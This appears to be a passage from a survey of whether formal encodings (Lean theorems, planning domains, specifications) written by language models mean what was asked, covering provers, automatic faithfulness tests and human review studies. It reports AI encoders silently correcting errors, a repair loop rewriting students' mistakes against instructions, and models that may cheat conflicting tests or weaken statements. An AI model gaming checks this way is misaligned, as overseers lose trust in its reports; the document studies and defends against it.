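### What h1 settled, and what it exposed

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler design than AlphaProof's. Its prover, h1, gives a general language model a Lean file, search tools and error messages, and keeps it working until it finds a proof or the money runs out. A separate program, SafeVerify, then compares the finished file with the original so that the model can't succeed by changing the statement or adding an axiom.

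With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 78 of 100 statements from the solved part of Formal Conjectures, compared with about 49 for a later version of AlphaProof without training on variants. h1 then attempted 236 targets marked as open and settled eight, including a result about patterns in two-colored whole numbers and the existence of a certain highly entangled quantum state.

Two of the eight became provable only after the researchers corrected the statements. Both are graph theory conjectures from a list called *Written on the Wall II*. The Lean version of one calculated a quantity from the graph itself instead of from its complement, which joins exactly those pairs of points that the graph doesn't. The other used the wrong measure of the longest path of a certain kind.

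The paper lists ten faulty entries. In a problem about the smallest triangle that a set of points must contain, the Lean version allowed negative areas and triangles with repeated corners. Suspiciously short disproofs from h1 revealed several of the errors. The best-known case was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was then open. Its Lean statement lacked the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two points to have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally include this condition in the definition of the spaces the conjecture is about. Without it, strange spaces provide counterexamples that are irrelevant to the actual conjecture.

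A failed proof attempt can also be a sign of a bad theorem statement. h1, running GPT-5.5, proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a widely used set of undergraduate contest problems. After the maintainers corrected the statement of one of the remaining two, seven of eight new attempts at it succeeded. The other problem seems to have just been difficult, since only one attempt in eight solved it.

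The same collection has helped to confirm major results. OpenAI used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for its Lean proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. It changed only technical details of the statement, such as notation and imports. Because the statement was public before the proof, OpenAI couldn't have shaped it to suit the argument. A statement published in advance can still be wrong, as the Poincaré example shows.

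### A gap that the formal prover repaired

The examples so far have been correct proofs of doubtful statements. *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) describes a correct statement whose original proof was wrong.

Erdős Problem 650 concerns m different whole numbers and any interval twice as long as the largest of them. The goal is to find how many of the numbers you can always pair with multiples of themselves in the interval, using each multiple only once. For m of 4 or more, the answer is 2√m, rounded up. GPT-5.4 Pro drafted a proof, and Aristotle translated it into Lean.

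One step of the draft assigns two multiples to each number, one in each half of the interval, and requires that no two numbers get the same pair. After the formal proof was finished, the mathematicians noticed that the draft's rule sometimes gave two numbers the same pair. This confused them, because Lean had accepted the result. When they translated the Lean proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. They used the new rule in their paper.

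The substitution did no harm, because any correct proof of the right statement is good enough. But the accepted file was not evidence that the draft was correct, and anyone who relied on it to publish the draft would have published an error. A similar change to the statement, such as an added hypothesis that made the theorem easier to prove, would have been much worse. Lean would have accepted that too, though a program such as SafeVerify could have caught the change by comparing the result with the original.

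### Why mathematics is a favorable setting

A reader can check whether a Lean theorem is faithful without reading its proof. The formalization of Problem 650 runs to 1,116 lines and h1's longest accepted proof to 7,124, while the statements usually take only a few. With a PDDL domain or a large set of constraints, the reader has to check every line, because every line is part of the problem.

The reader does need to know what the terms in the statement mean, and Mathlib helps with this. A language model that writes "ContinuousOn" is using a definition that many people have read and many other theorems depend on, whereas an encoder who writes "alarm-off" in a domain file has invented a term whose meaning depends entirely on that file. Contributors to Formal Conjectures are closer to the encoder's position when Mathlib lacks a concept and they have to define it themselves, as they did with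 the odd polynomials. They can still test the new definition by proving some of the many facts that mathematicians already know should follow from it.

A mathematical statement also doesn't have to match anything in the physical world. The extreme value theorem, for example, applies to whatever satisfies its hypotheses. By contrast, the laboratory's domain file becomes wrong if someone moves the keypad, even if the file perfectly translated what the manager wrote.

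Mistakes are also easier to undo in theorem proving than in robot planning. When people discover that a prover has settled the wrong conjecture, they correct the statement and mark the problem as open again, whereas a robot that has entered the laboratory with the alarm on can't undo that step.

Many experts read famous conjectures and discuss their exact wording in public. For example, they agreed on what Problem 728 meant within about a day of the first proof. By contrast, very few people will read the encoding of one shop's delivery routes.

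## Automatic tests of whether an encoding means what was asked

If nobody reads an encoding, a program has to check it for errors. The program has no access to what the manager meant, so it can test the encoding's meaning only by comparing the encoding with a stand-in, such as the original request or a second encoding. Shashank (2026) points out in *FCP* that no procedure can establish that an encoding is faithful, but a single case can establish that it isn't. If the delivery encoding allows ten units past the school and the manager says this is wrong, the encoding is unfaithful, however many other cases it gets right.

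The first two tests in this table look only at the encoding itself, and the others compare it with something else.

| Test | What goes in | What it detects | Which error passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The encoding | Text that breaks the rules of the formal language | Any well-formed mistake |
| Solvability | The encoding | Contradictions, and puzzles with too many answers | A missing limit, if a solution still exists |
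| Reference | The encoding and a trusted one | Differences between the two | A mistake in the reference |
| Translation back into prose | The encoding and the request | Missing or added clauses | A difference that ordinary prose hides |
| Agreement | Several encodings of one request | Mistakes that only some of them contain | A misreading that they share |
| Concrete cases | The encoding and cases with known answers | A wrong result on a tested case | A mistake that no tested case touches |
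| Language model as judge | The encoding and the request | Whatever the judge notices | Whatever the judge overlooks or also misreads |

Mohammad and Sheikh ran several of these tests on a set of 2,183 Lean statements, more than half of them unfaithful. They made the unfaithful ones by applying fixed rules, such as dropping a hypothesis. At a false-alarm rate of 2% to 3%, type checking caught 11% of the unfaithful statements, attempting a proof 41%, translating back into prose 59%, and using a language model as a judge 63%. Measuring how much of the wording matched a correct reference caught only 30%, presumably because changing one symbol can change a statement's meaning.

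### Parsing and solvability

A language model can get better at writing encodings that parse without getting much better at writing ones that mean what was asked. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three language models on writing program specifications. About a third to a half of the specifications that parsed were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more that parsed than the other two did, but only about a third of those were correct, so its overall score was only slightly higher.

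A prover can detect some statements that don't match the problem they encode. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) takes problems that have exactly one answer, puts different answers into the same Lean statement, and tries to prove each version. If the prover can show both that the answer is 3 and that it is 5, the statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, and 5.4% of the statements from three smaller, specialized systems. It can miss a statement that describes a different problem if only one answer to that statement is provable.

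### Nine games with a reference encoding

When a trusted encoding exists, a program can compare the new one with it directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) did this for world models with several players. The language models had to write stochastic games, which specify the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state and what each player observes.

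In the game track of this November 2026 study, five language models each encoded nine simple games three times, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A mechanical audit checked, among other things, that each file ran and that its probabilities added up to 1. Of the 135 files, 134 passed, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference the researchers wrote.

The researchers scored partial matches with F1, which combines coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated file reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated file's structure that also appears in the reference.

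F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose the reference has 10 transitions and the generated file has 40, of which 8 match. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1, which is 1 for a perfect match, is 0.32. The ordinary average would be 0.5, but F1 is closer to the lower number, so a file can't score well just by including everything.

The program paired the players, states and actions so that different names wouldn't count as differences, then compared the games over three moves. Mean F1 was 0.366, and half the files scored below 0.18.

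| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Every language model had higher coverage than precision, so the models tended to add structure rather than omit it. Some additions were plain errors. In one game, the reference had two bid levels and the instructions ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 used four and produced a file with 101 states.

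### When a mismatch is not an error

Other additions may be harmless. Suppose the reference treats a coin toss and the payment that follows as one transition, while a generated file puts a state between them. Every strategy earns the same in both games, but the generated game gets a lower score because of the extra state. To test their scoring program, the researchers gave it ten hand-written encodings that should have scored close to 1. Three scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which the researchers attribute to this kind of difference in detail.

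The scores and ranking also depend heavily on the metric. Under a looser metric that counts shared features, the same language models averaged between 0.52 and 0.82 on the same files, and Qwen moved from third place to first.

Scores varied more between games than between language models, from a mean of 0.095 on one game to 0.634 on another. Djaffal and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring games can reasonably be encoded in several ways, but a misreading shared by all five language models would also produce low F1 scores. The 28 exact matches are probably faithful, although the comparison would miss any difference after the third move. The other 106 valid files are some mixture of errors and reasonable alternatives.

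The study did not test whether a planner would choose different actions, which is what matters to most users. Oswald and colleagues' method of running each domain's plans in the other comes closer, because it compares what the two encodings allow instead of how they are built.

The study's other two tracks had more open-ended scenarios, so their references were looser. In the situational track, which covers decisions about things like scarce resources, 104 of 135 files passed the audit and mean F1 was 0.432. Four of the five language models mostly left out expected elements in this track. In the cultural track, 125 of 140 files passed and mean F1 was 0.553. Naming the country where a scenario took place changed Qwen's F1 by 0.144 but changed no language model's score on an automatic checklist by more than 0.02. Chance could explain some of the change in F1, since there was only one file per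 scenario and condition. The checklist is also a weak test, since all 135 files in the game track passed it.

References can also be wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook theorem that covers both real and complex vector spaces. The reference statement in ProofNet, a collection of formalized undergraduate mathematics, covered only the complex case until experts corrected it in a later version, so a comparison with the original reference would have counted a faithful encoding as a mismatch.

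### Translating the encoding back into prose

Most requests come without a reference, but the encoding can always be checked against the request itself. One language model can describe the encoding in prose, and another can compare the description with the request. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) compare them clause by clause, looking for clauses that appear in only one of the two.

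In their main example, the request is that after an item is inserted into a list at a valid position, the value at that position will be the inserted item. One encoding left out insertion at the end of the list. The omission was visible in its description, which required the position to be "less than the list size". Another encoding could crash if the inserted item was null, Java's marker for a missing value. Its description mentioned only that the two values were equal, so it received a perfect score.

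By itself, this method is only modestly better than guessing. Given a randomly chosen correct encoding and a randomly chosen incorrect one, it would rank the correct one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a language model that judges the encoding directly and 50% for chance.

### Agreement among several encodings

Another approach is to have a language model encode the request many times and keep the most common meaning. This works only if correct encodings outnumber those that share any one mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give a case where they don't. The task was to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, only 5 were correct and 8 made the same mistake of always allowing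 −1 as an answer, so a vote would have chosen a wrong specification.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the language model write the specification in two specially designed formal languages. Both can express the intended meaning, but they build it from different parts, so the model can't simply copy the structure of one version into the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative, which included voting.

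Writing a condition twice can also expose mistakes in a benchmark. In the collection behind *AuXSpec* (2026), each problem has two versions of the condition a program's output must satisfy, one in logic and one in executable code. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent revealed errors in 31 problems, about 1% of the total. In 26 of these, a specific input on which the versions gave different results showed the error.

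### Concrete cases and counterexamples

A specific input is often easier to judge than a formula. Liu and colleagues' system, Monty, uses such inputs to choose among encodings of a claim about a Java program:

1. A language model writes five candidate encodings.
2. A fuzz tester runs the program on many automatically generated inputs and records which candidates ever fail.
3. The system discards candidates whose back-translation matches the request poorly, then keeps the best one that always held and the best one that failed.
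4. If both kinds remain, the system finds an input on which they differ and asks the user which result is right. Researchers call this active learning.

Monty keeps a failing candidate because the program may be wrong or the user may be testing a false claim. In the list example, the two final candidates differed only when the inserted item was null.

The researchers tested Monty on 541 tasks. On the main set of 416, Qwen2.5-Coder's first encoding was correct 75.0% of the time, while 91.6% of the encodings Monty returned with that language model were correct. For GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 85.3% and 92.8%. Stronger language models gained less. On a subset of 96 tasks, GPT-5.5 went from 88.5% to 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 90.6% to 92.6%.

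Monty did much worse on 66 claims that the researchers deliberately made wrong or misleading. With GPT-oss, 61.3% of the returned encodings were correct, and with Qwen2.5-Coder only 22.7%. The question to the user made little difference, since it could help in only nine tasks in the main set with either language model. The "user" was a program that knew the correct encoding, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer.

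Other statements can serve as test cases for a theorem. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, a language model reads the prose and writes probes, statements that should or shouldn't follow from the theorem. A prover then checks these predictions against the Lean statement. In one case, the Lean version of a theorem about continuous functions on closed intervals had left out the word "closed". A probe about the function 1/x between 0 and 1, where the theorem fails, exposed the omission.

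This method caught 90% of the unfaithful statements with a 3% false-alarm rate. This test favored the method, because its probes target the same kinds of change the researchers used to make the statements unfaithful. On 384 statements written by a language model, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, agreement was 0.81 between two experts and 0.58 between the experts and a language model acting as judge. Using the method to choose among four candidate statements and to prompt for corrections cut the share of unfaithful results from 19.4% to 10.3%.

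The method has a logical weakness because a proved statement follows from any other statement, so all proved theorems imply one another. A perfect prover could therefore prove the extreme value theorem equivalent to its trivial version with swapped quantifiers. The test can distinguish them only when its prover, which stops after 30 seconds, can't prove the probe independently.

The method also accepted a false statement. The original theorem says that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version was about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses, and the theorem is false for monoids. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of non-negative whole numbers gives 0 only for (0, 0), but gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). A probe about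 this map would have exposed the mistake, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change from groups to monoids as a difference in convention that no probe can reveal.

### Giving the encoder a false statement

Some systems encode reasoning in order to find mistakes in it, for example in a student's proof. An encoder that quietly fixes the mistakes defeats the purpose. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three ways to be unfaithful:

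- **Error induction:** a correct step becomes a false formal statement.
- **Silent correction:** an incorrect step becomes a true formal statement.
- **Semantic drift:** the statement stays true or false as it should, but its meaning changes.

A prover can detect the first two without a reference. The researchers took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as correct, and had a language model alter each one to make it wrong. Other language models judged 97.8% of the alterations successful. The system being tested then encoded both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each. If the prover proved the altered version, the system had almost certainly corrected the mistake while encoding it.

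In one example, changing 45 to 51 made a step wrong. The encoder Kimina then declared x to be a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies the assumption 3^x = 5, so the wrong conclusion followed vacuously.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small language models trained for autoformalization and four general ones. All four specialized models often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at encoding correct steps, made the most on the three harder sets of problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer and did better than Goedel overall. The researchers suspect that training encoders to produce provable statements teaches them to fix errors instead of translating the text as written.

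A good score on this benchmark doesn't show that the encodings are faithful, because the test can't detect semantic drift. An encoder that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every incorrect one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

Validity checks can also cause silent corrections. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the formalization unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that would not compile in Lean, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The repair loop then changed the step until it compiled, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve mistakes.

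### A language model as judge

Strong language models can now often tell whether a Lean statement is faithful to the prose, but they are much worse at finding every error in an unfaithful one. Feng and colleagues tested this with FaithAlign, a set of 460 pairs of prose and Lean statements with the surrounding definitions. Experts linked each phrase in the prose to the corresponding Lean code and marked each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. Feng and colleagues then gave eight language models the same task.

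OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. Its overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements) of 93.1%. But its F1 for locating individual defects was only 47.8%, and it found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statements. When a statement had two or more defects, it found them all 4.5% of the time. A repair loop that relied on this judge could fix one defect and miss another.

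The researchers also removed the surrounding prose from some items, leaving 85 that could be either faithful or unfaithful depending on what the author meant. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. When the researchers supplied each possible context, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could evaluate either reading, but without the context it usually assumed one instead of flagging the ambiguity. A judge that does this could approve "exactly one" for the front desk without flagging that the request might mean something else.

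Accuracy figures for judges also depend on the answer key. *Fyan* (2026) reports a recheck of 300 statements from a benchmark for such judges, which changed 56 labels, all from faithful to unfaithful. Under the corrected labels, a structured audit was right on 43 statements that a direct judgement got wrong, and wrong on 24 that the direct judgement got right.

### Proving that a task is broken

Programming tasks often state what is wanted in both a prose description and a set of tests. If the two conflict, no program can satisfy both, and a language model told to pass the tests may cheat. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that such a conflict exists before any language model attempts the task.

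SpecGuard gives a language model the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and asks for a Lean specification. A separate call translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks the claim

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

which means that no program f meets both the specification and the tests. Suppose the description asks for the largest number in a list, and a test expects 3 for the list 3, 7, 5. The specification gives 7, so any program that follows it fails the test. The specification is itself a program, so Lean only has to run it and compare the results. Hiding the tests is essential, because a language model that saw the 3 might adjust the specification to fit.

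The researchers tried this on 349 real programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which filled all three roles in SpecGuard and also acted as a judge by majority vote over five attempts.

| Result | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict proved in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
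| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarm on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge, but only because it returned "inconclusive" so often. The judge detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that most of its detections come with a proof that others can check. It detected more conflicts, 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. On 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public software projects, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol detected nine (eight with proof), missed one and returned "inconclusive" on twelve.

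The proof covers only the Lean versions of the description and tests. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, 52 rested on faithful formalizations, 2 on weak ones and 6 on spurious ones. Of 99 wrong verdicts, the researchers traced 69% to the step that connects the specification to the tests and none to Lean's proof checking.

### Misreadings that encoders share

SpecGuard works because the description and the tests can contradict each other. If one language model writes both a program and its tests from the same request, a single misreading can affect both. Shashank had three language models write programs for ten requests, each containing a planted conflict. Every program passed the tests written by the same model but violated the request. In nine of the ten tasks, the three models resolved the conflict the same way, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the conflict.

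Shashank's system, FCP, has two language models encode the request without seeing the program or each other's work. All 33 violations would have passed the programs' own tests, but only three passed FCP. Those three were in one task, where both encoders and all three programmers had interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Adding another reading of the phrase removed the error, but someone first had to think of that reading.

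Language models trained on similar text probably share many such habits. For example, two of three mistook the market problem described earlier for a better-known puzzle. Using different language models or formal languages makes some coincidences less likely, but every encoder starts from the same request. If the request leaves a question open, agreement among the encoders shows only which answer they tend to assume.

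Disagreement is more useful because it can produce a specific question. Shashank requested, among other things, a checkout program with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the total. These rules conflict, because with shipping a $49.99 cart costs $54.98, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. FCP found this pair of carts before anyone had written a program. No solver can determine which rule should take priority, so FCP sends that question to the shop.

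## People checking encodings they did not write

Automatic tests can't establish that an encoding is faithful, so the obvious remedy is to have a person read it. However, a reader can overlook a missing constraint that a writer would have had to consider. Someone writing the delivery encoding by hand works from the manager's request and, on reaching the school road, has to type a limit or decide against one. Someone who reads "m + s = 10" and "minimize 5m + 3s" sees two correct lines and no sign that "s <= 2" is missing.

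A planning domain with 40 actions and 30 predicates has 1,200 possible preconditions, because each predicate could be a precondition of each action. Nearly all of them are correctly left out, so the reader has to spot the one that was left out by mistake, such as "alarm-off" for entering the laboratory.

Writers forget conditions too, and reading is easier than writing in one respect. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes earlier studies of temporal logic, a language for rules about time. Students and researchers made many mistakes when translating English into temporal logic, but tended to do well when translating it into English. Readers who understand what a specification contains can still miss what it leaves out. In another study the paper cites, students reading specifications in the language Z were right 89% of the time about symbols, but only 63% of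 the time about incomplete operations.

### Will the robot always win?

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can use temporal logic to check a robot's behavior. Their 62 participants came mostly from the general public, with some recruited from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with rules for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

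Suppose the rules require a blue robot to fetch the flag within 20 steps but don't mention one of the red players. Most routes the rules allow lead to a win, but one runs into that player, so the rules are invalid.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. When the rules permitted a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

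The participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. A manager might therefore fail to notice that the school-road limit is missing, even if the constraints were listed in English.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The game was new to everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well an engineer would check rules for a familiar machine. Still, such tests are rare. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people.

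### Programmers reading what a language model wrote

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Participants saw short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code that checks the function's result. They judged whether the assertions, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were correct.

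Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgments. In one example, the function returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not account for the removal of repeats, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it expected 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

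A reviewer with these rates would add little protection. If 10 of 100 encodings were wrong, the reviewer would reject about 5 of the wrong ones, along with 23 correct ones. About 7% of the accepted encodings would still be wrong.

The study counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected a right answer. The error that matters most for solvers is an encoding that accepts wrong answers. To assess this, participants rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior. Their ratings of correct assertions correlated at only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch.

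Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants did worse than with an exact comment and were more confident than with no comment. Experience with Python or with assertions made no detectable difference.

Ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the task. They did best when they could match the assertion against the documentation clause by clause, and one noticed a missing requirement that all inputs be integers. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A layout that puts each clause of the request beside the line that encodes it might therefore help, although the experiment didn't test one.

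Two smaller studies are more encouraging, but neither shows how many errors readers miss. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated program specifications written by a language model about as highly as the reference versions. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed structured descriptions of software behavior that language models had derived from food-safety law, and 64 of their 105 comments raised possible issues.

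### Engineers and expert reviewers

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by Bosch, the German engineering company, of 41 of its automotive engineers. Their answers indicated that formal notation and inconsistent specifications are hard to understand, but most still thought that formal verification could make systems safer.

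Another 13 engineers, all familiar with formal methods, then compared two ways of reporting a failed check. The first was the verifier's raw output, a sequence of system states that ends in a violation. The second added an explanation that named the faulty components and highlighted the relevant states and requirements. Most found the explanation quicker and easier to understand. The experiment had no control group and relied heavily on the engineers' own impressions. The results of Kaufman and colleagues give reason to distrust such impressions. The explanations are also available only when a check fails, so they cannot help when a missing requirement lets the check pass.

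Specialists with a checklist seem to do much better than the participants in these experiments. For *AuXSpec*, one researcher with Lean experience compared 300 machine-written problem files with their descriptions. The reviewer answered a fixed question about each part of the file and could record an error only with a test case that exposed it. The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors in the specifications. In nine of the 12, Lean had already accepted a proof that the two versions of the specification agreed, because both contained the same mistake.

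Attempts to prove this agreement exposed five errors, of which the reviewer caught three. In one of the two that the reviewer missed, the text read naturally as "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean grouped the symbols differently, and the resulting specification rejected every output. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some errors remain that neither method found.

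Even experts who write their own encodings need a further check. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers, and reviewed each statement in depth (*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 2026). Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The human reviewers confirmed the findings and corrected the statements. Checking a specific suspected error that a language model has pointed out is easier for a person than finding the error unaided.

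### Reading only the definitions that matter

A large Lean project can contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, most of which can't affect what its main theorem means. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that finds the ones that can. It works outward from the theorem:

1. Collect everything in the project that the theorem's statement mentions.
2. For each definition collected, add whatever its own text mentions, and repeat until nothing new appears.
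3. Leave out anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, because Lean has already checked the proof.
4. Add any axioms the project declares.

If everything on the resulting list is correct, and Lean's standard library and Mathlib are too, then the theorem means what it should. How much the list shrinks depends on whether the project is mostly proofs or mostly definitions.

| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to read |
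|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Existence of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| A cost bound for digital signatures | 23 | 20 |

Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure how long people took to read them or whether readers with the shorter list caught more errors.

The items that remain can be hard to read. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, traced one error in a project about statistical learning. Narrowing 119 files to the relevant definitions left about ten definitions to read. The affected theorem concerned a sequence of random quantities, each with an expected value of zero given everything known so far. One definition treated each quantity as known a step too early. The expected value of a known quantity is its value, so every quantity had to be zero. The theorem was therefore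 about sequences of zeros, and a reader could discover this only by noticing that an index should have been k + 1 instead of k.

### Examples, questions and reviewed definitions

A person can judge examples of what the rules allow instead of reading the rules. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*) tested one version of this with a similar capture-the-flag game. Some participants had to draw three permitted routes that won before answering "valid", or one permitted route that lost before answering "invalid". They were right 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 62% for people who only read the rules. The difference wasn't significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%.

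Drawing three winning routes does little to rule out a losing one. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A solver can search for such bad cases automatically. For the delivery encoding, it could find the permitted plan that sends the most units past the school, and a manager who saw that the plan sends 10 would probably object. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people such edge cases but have not tested the idea.

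Examples can also come from people who know the subject. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes a method in which, before anyone writes a specification, experts help define cases it should accept or reject. If only students can enroll in courses, for example, the specification should reject a case in which a professor is enrolled. The study examines whether language models can write such cases. This would save effort, but the tests could contain the same misreading as the encoding.

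Questions about ambiguous cases need even less reading. The shop owner in Shashank's example chooses between two rules for a pair of carts and never sees a formula. This seems the most promising method for people who can't read formal languages, but the evidence is thin. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a program stood in for the user, whereas a real manager might answer carelessly or not know the answer. Questions also can't help with a condition that every candidate encoding omits, because the candidates don't differ on it.

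When definitions are reused, one careful review can serve many problems. Kambhampati and colleagues' experts approve a planning domain that is then used for many tasks. Mathlib provides reviewed, reusable definitions for mathematics on a much larger scale, but it covers only part of what people need. Browning and colleagues judged that they could state the main results of 40 of 207 recent papers directly with Mathlib's existing definitions, and that writing the missing definitions for 30 others would be a major research project.

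A planning domain can go out of date after it has been reviewed, for instance when someone moves the laboratory's keypad, so someone has to decide when to review it again.

### Ten lines, forty actions and a library

The participants tested by Kaufman and colleagues spent about two minutes on each assertion. That pace gives a rough idea of how long it would take to check every line, although the participants missed half of the errors.

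| Encoding | Lines to read | Time at two minutes a line |
|---|---|---|
| Short specification | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Planning domain with 40 four-line actions | 160 | 5 hours |
| Library of 13 million lines, definitions and statements only | 34,000 | 1,140 hours |
| The same library in full | 13 million | 430,000 hours |

A manager could check the short specification during a coffee break, ideally against the original request. Checking the planning domain would take most of a working day, and probably longer, because its lines depend on each other. For example, whether "enter-lab" needs a precondition depends on what the other actions do to the alarm.

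*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) notes that a person would struggle to review a library of 13 million lines of code. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) analyzes one laboratory's machine-written Lean proofs and finds that a person would have to read only 0.263% of the code to check what the theorems mean. That share would be much larger in a library made up mainly of definitions.

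Even that small share was demanding to check, because the 38 theorem statements relied on 218 definitions written for the project, although Mathlib already defined the notions at issue. One file defined its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Readers have to verify each new definition, which nobody else has used. According to the laboratory's own records, AI agents had reviewed this material, and no human expert in the subject had checked it.

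Libraries now differ in how much human review they require. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) explains that human reviewers check both statements and proofs for Mathlib, so it grows slowly. Tau Ceti, a newer library built on Mathlib, grows much faster because AI agents review contributions against human-written standards. The paper proposes a compromise in which people check that the statements are right but nobody reads the proofs.

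AI reviewers are useful but not yet reliable enough to replace that human reading. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 statements and definitions from real Lean projects, 110 of which didn't match the intended mathematics. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time, while always answering "doesn't match" would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had supplied most of the answer key, and a person decided the cases it left uncertain. If both models misread a definition the same way, the test would count the mistake as correct.

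## When a language model makes the problem easier instead of solving it

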